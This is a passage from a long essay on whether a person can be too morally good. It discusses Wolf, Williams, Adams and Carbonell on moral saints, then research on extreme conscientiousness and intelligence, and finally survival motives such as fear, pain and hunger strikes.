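Two kinds of people could live like this. The Loving Saint gets from other people's happiness what most of us get from comfort, friendship and work we enjoy, so he helps gladly. The Rational Saint wants these things as much as anyone does, but gives them up out of duty and feels the loss. They would be hard to tell apart, since both would be extremely patient, considerate and slow to judge.

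Moral saints would also miss out on much the same things. Someone who spends every hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels or practise the oboe. Sarcastic wit would be hard even with time to spare, because it needs some resignation about people's faults, whereas a saint has reason to look for the best in people and keep trying to improve matters. Wolf doubted that a saint could laugh at a Marx Brothers film in good conscience. Elaborate cooking is difficult for a saint because nobody can show that a duck pâté in pastry is the best use of the labour it takes. People who make one have decided not to justify everything they do in this way, and a saint never makes that decision.

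A saint might still become good at golf, if a round of golf would secure a large donation to Oxfam. But his skill would be a happy accident, and he could not practise golf for its own sake.

Wolf thought that the saints' devotion to morality does damage that some other all-consuming passions do not. A woman who gives up most of her life to become an Olympic swimmer has one desire that is stronger than the rest, whereas someone who wants to be as morally good as possible has a desire of a higher kind, and treats her other desires as things she needs permission to act on. When the Loving Saint cancels his fishing trip without regret, we wonder how much he ever loved fishing. The Rational Saint does love it, but Wolf suspected him of something worse, perhaps a pathological fear of damnation or an extreme self-hatred. She thought both saints seemed to lack, or deny, a personal self. She saw a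 similar problem in the pure aesthete and the thoroughgoing egoist, so on her account the problem is not unique to morality, but it does not extend to every trait.

The diagnosis of the Rational Saint as self-hating is the least convincing part of the argument. A doctor who misses her daughter's birthday during an epidemic need not hate herself, since she may be staying at work because her patients will die if she goes home.

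### Whose loss is it?

Wolf's saints lose something in their own lives, but they are not bad for others. She thought it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn or Jane Austen, even though she considered Hepburn and Austen just as good as role models. The saints can also function as agents, since they form aims and carry them out.

Even this loss is unusual, because the Loving Saint may be very happy. He wants other people to flourish and spends his life helping them do so. Wolf accepted that his self-interest and his morality coincide. Her complaint was about which interests it is good for a person to have, judged from what she called the point of view of individual perfection. Anyone who thinks a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied should therefore conclude that the Loving Saint has lost nothing and that only the Rational Saint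 is badly off.

People may also find saints unattractive because saints make them feel guilty. Wolf agreed that guilt explains some of the dislike, and that dislike of this kind is no argument against sainthood. But she thought that people ought to admire wit, grace and skill, so a saint who lacks them lacks something good. This seems right, but it does not show that a life with these qualities is at least as good as a saint's. Her support for that step comes mostly from the ideals people already have, and a critic can reply that people choose ideals that let them keep their hobbies.

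On one reading of Kant, someone could be morally perfect without giving up so much, because moral perfection requires only that she never break a limited set of duties, including some duties of benevolence. She could still spend most evenings playing the oboe. Wolf thought this put an artificial limit on goodness, because it implies that a woman who gives far more than duty requires is morally no better than one who gives only what it requires. Wolf preferred to say that moral goodness has no upper limit and to deny that it is always better to be morally better.

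### Projects, and one thought too many

Wolf drew on Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams worried that moral theories alienate people from their deepest values and projects. He was especially interested in "ground projects", the desires that give someone's life meaning and carry her into the future. Composing music could be one. Such a project can conflict with morality, but as *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* points out, it need not be selfish and may even require self-sacrifice.

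Williams's main target was utilitarianism. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job working on it. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the post. In another, Jim can save a group of prisoners from execution by shooting one of them. On a utilitarian view, George should take the job and Jim should shoot, although Venkatesh notes that Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. Williams objected largely to how an agent has to regard her own life to reach these answers. She must treat her deepest commitments as one set of preferences among everyone's, and set them aside whenever acting on them would leave people worse off overall. Williams thought this cut people off from their own actions and convictions.

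A perfect utilitarian can still function as an agent. She has a fixed aim, the general good, and may pursue it very effectively. But she cannot keep a project once she could do more good without it. If running a clinic in one country is her life's work, she must be ready to close it as soon as she could do slightly more good in another country.

In Williams's best-known example, a man can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Suppose he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Williams said that the man has had one thought too many, since his wife might have hoped that he would save her just because she is his wife.

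Wolf extended this to the pleasures a utilitarian might allow herself. She could grow roses, because rest makes her more useful and her enjoyment is part of the general happiness. But she would have to check from time to time that the roses were still worth growing, and be willing to dig them up if they were not. Wolf thought that only weak and rather peculiar passions could survive on these terms, because a real lover of roses loves them for their beauty and delicacy. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J.J.C. Smart, Williams similarly argued that people cannot be truly spontaneous and uncalculating while they reassure themselves that it is all for the best.

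Most decent people hold their attachments conditionally, so this objection needs some care. A man who would give up his rose garden for a field hospital in a war may love his roses as much as anyone. He rarely thinks about that condition because it is unlikely to arise, whereas the utilitarian faces it nearly every day because so many people need help. In a world with little suffering, a utilitarian with the same character could garden for most of the afternoon. How much a saint has to give up therefore depends on the state of the world as well as on how good she is.

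Williams also argued that strict utilitarians could do harm. Suppose an opponent knows that a utilitarian will always take the least bad action needed to prevent the worst outcome. He can keep raising the stakes, and each time she must strike first to prevent something worse. She can justify each step, but the result is a disaster. People firmly disposed to hold back, even when doing so looks harmful, may keep such a conflict small.

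A utilitarian can answer that she too would train herself to hold back, since she can foresee the disaster. Williams replied that her theory would then no longer guide her thinking. That may count against utilitarianism, but it helps the saint, who only has to be good and can reason in whatever way works best.

### What actual saints are like

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints, such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi, are nothing like this. St Francis was eccentric, and Gandhi offended people by being very truthful, which is hard to combine with being very nice. Saints may lack some ordinary pleasures, but an exceptional capacity for joy is more typical of them than gloom, and many people have left everything to follow a saint.

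Adams traced the mistake to Wolf's definition of a moral saint, which equates "a person whose every action is as morally good as possible" with "a person who is as morally worthy as can be". But it is odd to call someone morally imperfect for taking a half-hour nap when she could have been examining her conscience. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his hospital in Africa and played it before he realised that this would help him raise money. He could probably have used the time for something morally worthier, but hardly anyone thinks less of him for playing.

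Real saints also differ from Wolf's in what they are devoted to, since Adams regarded sainthood as essentially religious. Wolf's saint can never stop, because he faces endless need with limited resources. A religious saint believes that God's goodness is enough for every need, and so has time for things that don't have to be done. Saints share in God's interests, and since God presumably cares about beauty as well as morals, Adams saw no reason why Bach could not have been a saint.

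Some great artists probably couldn't have been moral saints. Adams admired Edvard Munch's paintings but would not wish the kind of unhappiness they express on anyone he cared about. His example is a good objection to inferring that a trait is worth striving for because people admire it. If people can admire Munch without wanting to be like him, they can admire a sarcastic wit in the same way, and a saint's lack of it may be no great loss. The objection works less well for playing the oboe, which doesn't require unhappiness.

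Adams is closer to Wolf on maximising than he first appears, though. He agreed that morality, understood as concern for other people's good, is too narrow to deserve a person's maximal devotion. He thought such devotion belongs to God, and that giving it to morality would be idolatry. So his saints are healthy partly because they are not maximising moral goodness in Wolf's sense. This leaves readers who don't believe in God without an object broad enough for maximal devotion to be safe.

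Carbonell's *What Moral Saints Look Like* (2009) gives the secular example of Paul Farmer, a Harvard doctor who built a rural clinic in Haiti while still a student. The clinic grew into an organisation that treats some of the poorest patients in the world. Carbonell relies on Tracy Kidder's 2003 book about him, *Mountains Beyond Mountains*. Farmer took no salary from the organisation, slept at most four hours a night, and lived alternately in a hut and in the basement of his office. He would walk for hours to see one patient. When Kidder remarked on his schedule, Farmer said that if he did not work this hard, someone would die who didn't have to.

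He was also funny, rude about bureaucrats and often gloomy. A grateful patient once gave him unpasteurised milk in a dirty bottle. He thanked her warmly in Creole, then told Kidder in English that he couldn't wait to drink it. Several people in the book felt guilty around him but sought out his company anyway.

Carbonell uses Farmer to question the traits on Wolf's list. A saintly doctor who is patient and charitable towards everyone will be patient with corrupt officials and trust people who will cheat his patients, so he will do less good. If he is patient and charitable only when that is warranted, he isn't cloying. The difference is like the one between boldness and courage. The saint who is "very, very nice" has a great deal of niceness, which is a raw trait like boldness, while a morally perfect person would have the right amount.

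Carbonell also thinks that people confuse two ways of caring about morality. Asked what he is doing today, one man might answer "morally good things" and another "seeing patients". The first cares about goodness as such, which makes him a little chilling, while the second cares about the sick. The philosopher Michael Smith called it a fetish to be motivated only by the thought of doing what is right, and Carbonell suggests that Wolf's saint is unattractive because he has this fetish. The two kinds of concern can go together, though. Someone who fights voter intimidation probably has to see it as unjust, as well as caring about the people it keeps from voting.

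This answers the objection that a moral saint would be smug, and probably the objection that he would be humourless. It less clearly answers the argument that moral devotion crowds out other interests. Farmer had hardly any hobbies, though Carbonell says his work gave him interests such as travel, languages and the study of other people's religions. In Wolf's terms these are happy accidents, since Farmer would presumably have given them up if they had stopped helping patients.

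Farmer was not at the maximum, either. He once spent a great deal to send a single Haitian boy to Boston for surgery, and he wrapped a six-pack of beer as a Christmas present for a homeless alcoholic. Both acts were kind, but a strict maximiser would probably have found better uses for the money. Carbonell concedes that someone who could respond only to moral reasons would be robotic and humourless, and that nobody as interesting as Farmer could meet that standard, but she denies that moral perfection in a human being would look like this. Farmer does show that a person can go much further towards sainthood than almost anyone does and remain good company. But he is a single case, and his biographer found him fascinating enough to follow around the world, whereas duller people who worked just as hard are less likely to have had a book written about them.

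### Is a duller life a fair price?

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can accept everything Wolf says about the saint's life and still recommend it. Suppose Ruth plays the oboe for ten hours a week. If she spent those hours working for £20 an hour, 50 weeks a year, she could give away another £10,000 a year. If it costs £5,000 to save a life, her donations would save two more lives a year, or eighty over forty years. Her playing probably adds less to the world than those eighty people would.

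Wolf anticipated this and largely agreed. She wrote that the happiness gained from a rounder life would be "pathetically small" beside what a devoted person could do for the sick and the starving. She added that a world in which everyone was a saint would probably be less happy than one with more varied people, but that does not excuse Ruth while nearly everyone else still has some pursuit like her oboe. Wolf disagreed that the moral comparison settles how Ruth should live. In her view, Ruth's love of music is a positive reason in its own right, and she does not need moral permission to act on it.

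When the two points of view conflict, however, Wolf has no rule for deciding between them, and she doubted that a satisfactory one could exist. Her paper offers little to persuade someone who thinks that two lives a year plainly outweigh the oboe. But even someone who thinks this concedes that Ruth loses something, so she may be worse off for being as good as possible even if she is right to do it.

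Taking time for rest and pleasure may reduce the good a person does by less than the example suggests, because people wear out. Suppose that Ruth gives up all rest and pleasure and works 80 hours a week for others, but breaks down after five years and never works again. She has given 20,000 hours. At 50 hours a week she might last for thirty years and give 75,000, so she does far less good by trying to make every hour as good as possible. Carbonell calls Wolf's saint self-defeating for this reason, and adds that anyone who tried to find the best possible action at every moment would spend much of the day deliberating.

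The remedy she considers comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that in fact does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Such a person can play the oboe without calculating how much good it does, and may even need to love it for its own sake, because playing only to refresh herself might not work.

This shows that Wolf's definition contains two things to maximise, the goodness of each act and the goodness of the whole life, and that maximising the first can reduce the second. But even if Ruth maximises the second, she doesn't get back everything she had. She gets only as much music as keeps her working, which may not be much if she turns out to be like Farmer, who managed on very little sleep.

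### Kidney donors and harmful help

People who give a kidney to a stranger are easier to study than saints. In 2014 the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues compared brain scans of 19 such donors and 20 people who had not donated. On average, the donors' right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear, was larger and reacted more strongly to frightened faces. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern. In a later study, Marsh's group asked donors and others to choose between keeping money and sharing it with people ranging from close friends to strangers. Most people give up much less for a stranger than for a friend, but this drop was far smaller among the donors.

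These results count against the idea that extreme generosity must be a sign of something wrong. If a strong response to other people's fear helped motivate the donors, the results also suggest that they are more like the Loving Saint than the Rational Saint. But the samples are small, and scans taken after the operation can't show that the brain difference caused the donation. Hospitals also screen potential donors for psychological problems, so donors as a group should look healthy regardless of any link between altruism and illness.

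The studies provide even less evidence about crowding out. Giving a kidney is a very large sacrifice, but a donor makes it once and can go back to her job and to playing the oboe after a few weeks of recovery, whereas Wolf's saint gives up that time permanently.

The engineer Barbara Oakley has described the opposite kind of case. She edited a collection called *Pathological Altruism*, and in a 2013 paper she applied the term to attempts to help others that instead cause harm an outsider could reasonably have foreseen. A plausible example is a husband who keeps covering for his wife's drinking, which is bad for her and probably for him.

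Such cases are common enough to matter, but they cannot show that altruism becomes harmful as it increases, because harm is already part of the definition. A lifetime of well-judged sacrifice would not meet that definition, though a single thoughtless favour would. The husband's fault may be that he cannot see, or cannot bear to see, what his help is doing. A morally perfect person would presumably see it, if moral perfection includes practical wisdom.

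Oakley's cases become more worrying if benevolence rises but judgement doesn't. Someone who wants to help more will take on more projects. If she chooses the new ones as well as the old, the good and the harm grow in proportion, and she does more net good as long as the old projects did more good than harm. But people usually start by helping where they understand the situation, with their own families or in their own line of work. As her benevolence grows, she will run out of such places, and she is likely to understand each further project less well.

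## Conscientiousness and intelligence measured at the high end

Farmer, Elliot and the husband who covers for his wife's drinking are single cases that writers chose because they are striking. Psychologists can also measure a trait in thousands of people and check whether those with the most of it fare worse than those with a little less.

In 2011 the psychologists Adam Grant and Barry Schwartz argued that every positive trait has costs as well as benefits, and that at high levels the costs outweigh the benefits. Jason Pierce and Herman Aguinis (2013) made a similar claim about management, which they called the too-much-of-a-good-thing effect, and thought it explained many puzzling results in that field. *The ABC for Studying the Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect* defines the effect as occurring when more of something at first improves an outcome and then, past some point, makes it worse.

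"Too much" of a trait can mean more than the best amount, or so much that having none would be better. Suppose Priya, an accountant, has written a report with 16 errors, each of which will cost her firm £10. Each time she checks the report she finds half of the remaining errors, and each check costs £15 of her time. The first check saves £80, the second £40, the third £20 and the fourth only £10, so she should stop after three, which leaves the firm £95 better off than no checking. Every further check loses money, but she would have to check eleven times before the firm would have done better with a colleague who never checks. If she checks six times, she is past the best point but still much more useful than that colleague, and it would be odd to call her pathological.

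### Testing for a downturn

Let *x* be how much of a trait people have and *y* how well they do. Researchers usually fit the equation *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² to their data. The line is straight if *c* is zero, but if *c* is negative it bends downwards and peaks where *x* = –*b*/2*c*. They then check whether *c* is significantly different from zero, which means that chance alone would rarely produce a value so far from zero. The blog Data Colada reviewed about a dozen papers that claimed to find such a peak, and all of them relied on this test.

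A curve can rise more and more slowly without ever falling, as logarithms do. A quadratic equation, however, produces a parabola, and any parabola that bends downwards eventually falls. When the equation is fitted to the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the fitted curve peaks between 82 and 83 and then falls, even though the logarithms keep rising. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, found that under realistic conditions the quadratic test can report a peak every time when there is none.

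Simonsohn instead divides people into groups with low and high values of *x* and fits a separate straight line to each. There is evidence of a peak only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each only shows the average slope on its side. Choosing the dividing point is the hard part. Simonsohn's procedure moves it to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one, so he called it Robin Hood. When he applied the test to two published psychology papers that had claimed a peak, the first line rose clearly in both, but the second was far from falling significantly.

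A reader soon found that the new test gave false positives about 20% of the time when the data were much noisier on one side than on the other, and Simonsohn corrected this by calculating the margins of error differently. The test can also miss a real downturn if almost no one in the sample scores above the point where it starts.

### Conscientious employees

Conscientious people plan ahead, keep things in order, follow rules and control their impulses. Conscientiousness predicts job performance better than the other main personality traits do. But an employee could plausibly be too conscientious, unable to hand in work until it is perfect or too busy organising files to help anyone.

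Carter, Dalal and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Curvilinear Relationships Between Conscientiousness and Job Performance*, counted 34 tests for such a curve in seven earlier articles, and only 15 found one. They suspected that the curve was hidden by the usual way of scoring questionnaires, which assumes that the more conscientious people are, the more strongly they agree with statements describing a conscientious person. But a disorganised man disagrees with "I have a daily planner, but struggle to keep it up to date" because he has no planner, and a very organised woman disagrees because hers is never out of date. They think something similar happens with plainer statements. An extremely conscientious person may not fully agree that he likes to follow the rules, because he follows them whether he likes it or not. The usual method would then give him a middling score.

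They therefore used ideal-point scoring, which assumes that people agree most with the statements closest to their own level and disagree with statements that are too strong or too weak for them. They applied it to one sample of 1,258 employees and another of 1,570 employees of a retail chain, and compared the scores with supervisors' ratings of the employees' work, helpfulness and misconduct, among other things. The curve was significant in all eight tests with ideal-point scores, but in only three with ordinary scores.

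The curves are shallow, however. Adding the squared term explained an additional 0.6% to 2.1% of the differences in performance between employees. According to the published equation for the first sample, performance on main tasks peaks at about 0.8 standard deviations above average conscientiousness. The equation predicts performance 0.1 standard deviations below that peak for employees two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and nearly 0.6 below it for those two standard deviations below average.

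Even this small downturn is uncertain, because Carter and colleagues tested for a curve using only a squared term. Performance may rise steeply among careless employees and then level off, in which case the fitted parabola would turn down on the right only because of its shape. The new scoring method might also contribute. When someone disagrees with an item, the method uses his other answers to infer whether he is too organised to agree or not organised enough. If this inference is sometimes wrong, a few mediocre employees will be scored among the most conscientious and lower that group's average performance. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaires were not written for this kind of scoring.

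In a third sample of 1,737 employees, they used the equations to choose 100 people, as if hiring them, and then looked up what had happened to them. Averaged over the different measures of performance, fewer of the people chosen with ideal-point scores had left because of bad performance or stopped turning up, and more had left for a new job. This check is useful because it relies on records rather than supervisors' opinions. But the numbers must be small, since only 100 people were chosen. A fall of 66% in one kind of departure may mean that one person left for that reason instead of three.

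The kind of job probably matters too. Le, Oh and colleagues (2012), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, found a curved relationship between conscientiousness and job performance in a sample of 602 employees but not in another of 956. Their results suggested that the complexity of a job affects the shape of the curve, which bent most in simple jobs. Carter and colleagues calculated from Le's results that even in those jobs, an employee three standard deviations above average in conscientiousness would outperform one three below by about a third of a standard deviation. Carter's own samples came from fast food and shops, where taking extra care over a task may bring little benefit. Rice Business' *When do positive personality traits become workplace problems* describes experiments in the US Navy in which people did several tasks at once on a screen. Exceptional conscientiousness made little difference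 at the normal pace, and more of it was not always better when the researchers sped the tasks up to imitate an emergency.

Research on people's lives more broadly gives less support for a downturn. In *No evidence of a curvilinear relation*, Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko (2021) studied four samples, of 8,332, 2,136, 4,963 and 753 people, and found no point at which high conscientiousness became clearly bad for relationships, work or health. Psychologists who looked for a downturn in happiness at high levels of self-control also found little sign of one.

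These results are compatible with Carter's. A fast-food supervisor may be slightly less pleased with an employee who keeps wiping a clean counter, while the same habits may not harm the employee's home life or health. If both sets of results are right, Grant and Schwartz's claim has to be stated for a particular outcome. Conscientiousness would have a best level for some outcomes and, within the range of these samples, no best level for others.

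One study, *The Downsides of Extreme Conscientiousness for Psychological Well-being*, did find a curved relationship between conscientiousness and well-being. It measured the separate parts of conscientiousness in 912 people, along with their satisfaction with life and work, self-esteem, moods and stress. The curve was weaker for the trait as a whole than for some of its parts, and the parts most closely linked to obsessive-compulsive personality tended to go with lower well-being. It may therefore be a mistake to treat conscientiousness as one thing when asking whether people can have too much of it, since someone could be extremely hard-working without needing every object on her desk to be straight.

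### Questions that say "too much"

Obsessive-compulsive personality disorder looks like excessive conscientiousness, because people with it are preoccupied with order, perfection and control. (It is a different condition from obsessive-compulsive disorder.) If the disorder is the top end of conscientiousness, people who score high on conscientiousness should often have it. For a long time, most questionnaires showed hardly any link between the two.

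Haigler and Widiger (2001), in *Experimental manipulation of NEO-PI-R items*, thought the questions were to blame. They judged that 90% of the conscientiousness questions in the best-known personality questionnaire asked about the useful side of the trait. They therefore rewrote the statements, adding "excessively" to "I keep my belongings neat and clean", for example, and phrases such as "too much" to others. They gave both versions to 86 adult psychiatric outpatients, together with three questionnaires for the disorder.

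In *Conscientiousness and Obsessive-Compulsive Personality Disorder* (2011), Samuel and Widiger found that the original statements had correlations of .27, –.15 and –.02 with the three questionnaires for the disorder, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. With the reworded statements, the correlations were .69, .47 and .69. Samuel and Widiger then gave seven questionnaires for the disorder to 536 students, some of them added because they had reported many symptoms. The typical correlation was .18 for the original statements and .52 for the reworded ones. *Experimental Manipulation of the BFI-2, IPIP-NEO-120, and the IPC-5* (2022) made the same change to three other personality questionnaires, and the link with the disorder again became stronger.

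The finding is solid, but it can be read in two ways. Haigler and Widiger concluded that the disorder is extreme conscientiousness, and that ordinary questionnaires don't measure the extreme. A sceptic will say that the rewording added the problem. A woman who enjoys keeping her house spotless would agree with the original statement but not the reworded one, because she doesn't think her neatness excessive. A man whose house is only fairly tidy, but who worries about it constantly, may do the opposite. People who agree with the reworded statement are saying that they have more of the trait than is good for them, so the claim that they have more symptoms is close to true by definition.

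Samuel and Widiger anticipated part of this objection. They reply that the rewording reversed the value judgement in each statement but kept its subject, and that scores on the reworded statements still had a typical correlation of .61 with other measures of conscientiousness. They also cite research in which questionnaires about personality problems seemed to measure the same traits as ordinary questionnaires, only at more extreme levels. This is reasonable evidence that the disorder and the trait are related, but it doesn't show that everyone with enough of the trait has the disorder. Showing that would require statements that describe an extreme amount of the trait without judging it, such as "I start the page again if I have to cross out a word" or "I have never been late for anything".

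The definition of the disorder has the same feature as the reworded statements. The American Psychiatric Association's manual describes a preoccupation with order "at the expense of flexibility, openness, and efficiency". A person who is extremely orderly but also flexible does not fit this description. In the terms used for Anna, the manual describes order at the expense of other traits rather than a great deal of order alone.

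People diagnosed with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder may not be worse off overall. Samuel and Widiger mention several studies that found no link between the disorder and difficulties in everyday life, and one that linked it with higher status and wealth. They think current measures of the disorder mix useful and harmful conscientiousness. If so, the diagnosis is a poor way to find the point where conscientiousness becomes harmful.

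### Very intelligent people

Tests of intelligence avoid some of these problems, since they ask people to solve puzzles rather than to describe themselves. There is also a popular belief to test. Many people think that intelligence stops helping, or begins to hurt, somewhere above an IQ of 100 or 120. (IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.)

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, used four long-running studies that tested 48,558 people in the United States and Britain when they were young and later recorded their education, jobs, income, health and social lives. For most outcomes, higher scores went with better results in a nearly straight line. The other outcomes usually had no meaningful relation to scores. On average, intelligence explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the kind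 of outcome. Nearly all departures from a straight line were too small to matter in practice. Clearer Thinking compared people with low, average and high IQs in its own data and also found that the differences between the groups were mostly negligible.

A study of Swedish men who had been through conscription seems to point the other way. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* reports that earnings rose with intelligence overall, but not among men with very high or very low earnings. The top 1% of earners even scored slightly lower on intelligence than the men just below them in pay. This does not show that the most intelligent men earn less, because the study compared intelligence across levels of pay, whereas Brown and colleagues started with people's intelligence and looked at their later outcomes.

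Suppose there are 1,000 brilliant men and 10,000 who are fairly bright. If 2% of the brilliant men and 1% of the fairly bright men reach the top level of pay, that level will have 20 brilliant men and 100 fairly bright ones. Being brilliant doubles a man's chances, but only one in six top earners is brilliant. If pay at the very top depends heavily on luck or family, the best-paid men need not be cleverer than the men just below them.

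The evidence about mental illness conflicts more openly. Karpinski and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Of these, 26.7% reported being diagnosed with a mood disorder such as depression, and 20% with an anxiety disorder. The researchers put the national figures at around 10% for each, and suggested that very intelligent people react more intensely to their surroundings, both physically and mentally.

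Williams and colleagues later found no increase in mental disorders among very intelligent people in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million middle-aged volunteers. They compared roughly 16,000 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the British average with 236,000 people who scored closer to it. The two groups had similar rates of most mental disorders, but the very intelligent group had about 30% lower odds of general anxiety and of post-traumatic stress disorder. The very intelligent group also had more allergies, as the Mensa members had.

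The most likely explanation is that people entered the samples in different ways. Most people clever enough for Mensa never join. Those in the Mensa sample chose to take the test, pay a subscription and answer the survey, and some of them may have joined to find company because they were unhappy where they were. Suppose that 10% of people with very high IQs have a mood disorder, the same as everyone else, but that these people are 3.3 times as likely as the rest to join and reply. About 27% of the replies would then come from people with a mood disorder, which is what Karpinski and colleagues found. Nobody has measured that figure of 3.3, so this does not prove that the Mensa result is false, but it shows that the result could appear even if intelligence has no effect on mood.

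UK Biobank has a milder version of the same problem. Only about one in twenty of those invited took part, and they were healthier than average. But the very intelligent and the less intelligent were recruited in the same way, so the comparison is biased only if illness kept one group away more than the other. This could have happened if, for instance, very intelligent people with depression were especially unwilling to take part. The effect would have to be large to hide the fact if very intelligent people had two or three times the rate of mood disorders of other people.

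Almost all of these outcomes concern whether intelligence or conscientiousness is bad for the person who has it. Apart from the supervisors' reports of theft and rule-breaking, they provide very little evidence about whether either trait is bad for others. None of them addresses Kant's worry about the gifts of a villain. A punctual and brilliant official who was promoted for serving a murderous government would count as a success on education, income and job performance.

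### How far the samples reach

The samples also contain few people at the extreme high end of either trait. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 130 or more, and one in 740 is at least three above, which is 145 or more. Nickel's four samples total 16,184 people, of whom only about 22 should be that far above average in conscientiousness. Among Brown's 48,558 people, about 65 should have an IQ over 145, and one or two an IQ over 160, if the tests could tell them apart. The very intelligent group in UK Biobank consists mostly of people just above its cutoff, and the group's average IQ should be about 136.

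Studies could easily miss a downturn beyond that range. Suppose that someone's performance is *z* – 0.01*z*², where *z* is the number of standard deviations they are above average. At three standard deviations, the squared term subtracts only 0.09, which a study of this kind would probably not detect. The curve would look straight across the range of people tested so far, even though it peaks at 50 standard deviations and returns to zero at 100.

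It is hard to say what 50 standard deviations of conscientiousness would be. Questionnaires and IQ tests mainly rank people, and on a bell curve the most conscientious of the eight billion people alive would be only a little more than six standard deviations above average. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" beside every statement gets the maximum score, but much higher levels of conscientiousness may be possible.

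## Whether fear, hunger and the wish to survive would remain

An agent far more conscientious than anyone alive would still need food, air and sleep. Her motives would determine whether she kept getting them, and people have at least three kinds of motive for staying alive.

Suppose Anna's boat has capsized and she is swimming for the shore. She may swim because she is freezing and terrified. Cold and terror are felt urges, like hunger, pain or the need to breathe. She may also swim because she wants to live for its own sake, and would want to even if she felt calm. That is a final desire. Or she may want to survive because one of her crew is lying unconscious on the rocks and only she knows where he is. That desire is instrumental, and she would lose it if she saw another boat pick him up.

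Felt urges and instrumental desires are easy to confuse because writers use the word "drive" for both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the word suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return helps people achieve most of their aims by keeping them out of trouble, but people wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

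### People who lack an urge

An American woman known as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took her to a haunted house and an exotic pet shop, and showed her horror films, but she never seemed afraid. Although she had always said she hated snakes, she held one in the shop for about three minutes and asked 15 times to touch larger and more dangerous ones. She said she was curious. A man had once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked through the same park the next day.

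S.M. presumably wants to live, but she lacks the fear that keeps other people away from knives. Anna seemed to need some pull towards danger, as well as a lack of fear, before she would launch for an empty dinghy. In S.M.'s case, ordinary curiosity was apparently enough of a pull once there was no fear to oppose it.

In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other women with similar damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide. A single breath is harmless but makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three women panicked, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. S.M. waved at the mask and called for help, and it was apparently the first fear she had felt since childhood. So she had lost her fear of external threats but could still panic when she felt she was suffocating. An agent could therefore lose one survival-related urge and keep the others.

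People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain. James Cox and colleagues (2006) traced one form of the condition to a single gene in three families from northern Pakistan. The first case they heard of was a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof while playing with friends. All six of the relatives they examined had injured their lips or tongues, usually by biting them as small children. The older ones had learned which accidents ought to hurt, and could pretend to be in pain after a football tackle.

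Nothing suggests that the boy cared less about living than his friends did. If he had felt pain, it would probably have taught him caution long before he could think about danger. An adult with the condition can check her feet for cuts and test her bathwater with a thermometer, but she has to know what to check and remember to do it.

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can have almost the opposite effect, leaving a person able to think but unable to start acting on her own. The neurologist Dominique Laplane studied patients with this "auto-activation deficit" in the 1980s. They did well on intelligence tests but spent their days doing nothing, and they said that their minds were empty. One stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, but could move as soon as his son told him to. *Drowning Mr. M.*, a 2005 article by Patrick Verstichel and Pascale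 Larrouy, describes a man with such damage who stopped swimming in a pool, sank, and had to be rescued.

Elliot was busy all the time and chose badly, whereas these patients can often say what would be sensible but do not do it. If Mr. M. wanted to live for its own sake, that desire had no effect when he needed it. These cases show that a person can lose one motive for survival and keep others, and that knowing about a danger protects people less well than feeling it. They cannot show what maximising a trait does, because none of these people has a trait at its maximum.

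### Willpower and hunger strikes

Unlimited willpower would not remove anyone's urges. A person who never felt hungry would need no willpower to fast.

In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in Northern Ireland, after 46 to 73 days without food. Bobby Sands, the first to die, kept a diary for the first seventeen days of his strike. In the last entry he wrote that the body "fights back sure enough", but that in the end everything comes back to the mind. His hunger continued, but it no longer determined what he did.

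Hunger is a less useful example for the later weeks, because the pangs usually fade after the first few days of a total fast. By then the men had to keep refusing food while knowing that they were dying and could stop. They were demanding, among other things, the right to wear their own clothes, and most of them would presumably have preferred to win and live. So their desire to live for its own sake probably persisted too, but their cause outweighed it.

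An agent whose willpower never failed would still feel hunger, fear and love of life, but none of them could make her eat if she had decided not to. Her survival would therefore depend on her continuing to judge that she should live.

Even a person with maximal willpower could not kill herself by holding her breath. Most people give up when the urge to breathe becomes unbearable, but she would hold out until she fainted and then start breathing again automatically. Some of what keeps people alive is reflex rather than motive, so willpower cannot overrule it.

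### Schopenhauer on compassion

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that compassion, unlike willpower, could abolish the wish to live. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1819), he argued that separate things and people are only how reality appears to minds that arrange everything in space and time. Underneath is a single blind striving, which he called the will. Hunger, fear and sexual desire are this will as it appears in a living body, so every creature wants above all to live. But if there is only one will, people are separate only in appearance, and a torturer and his victim are really the same being.

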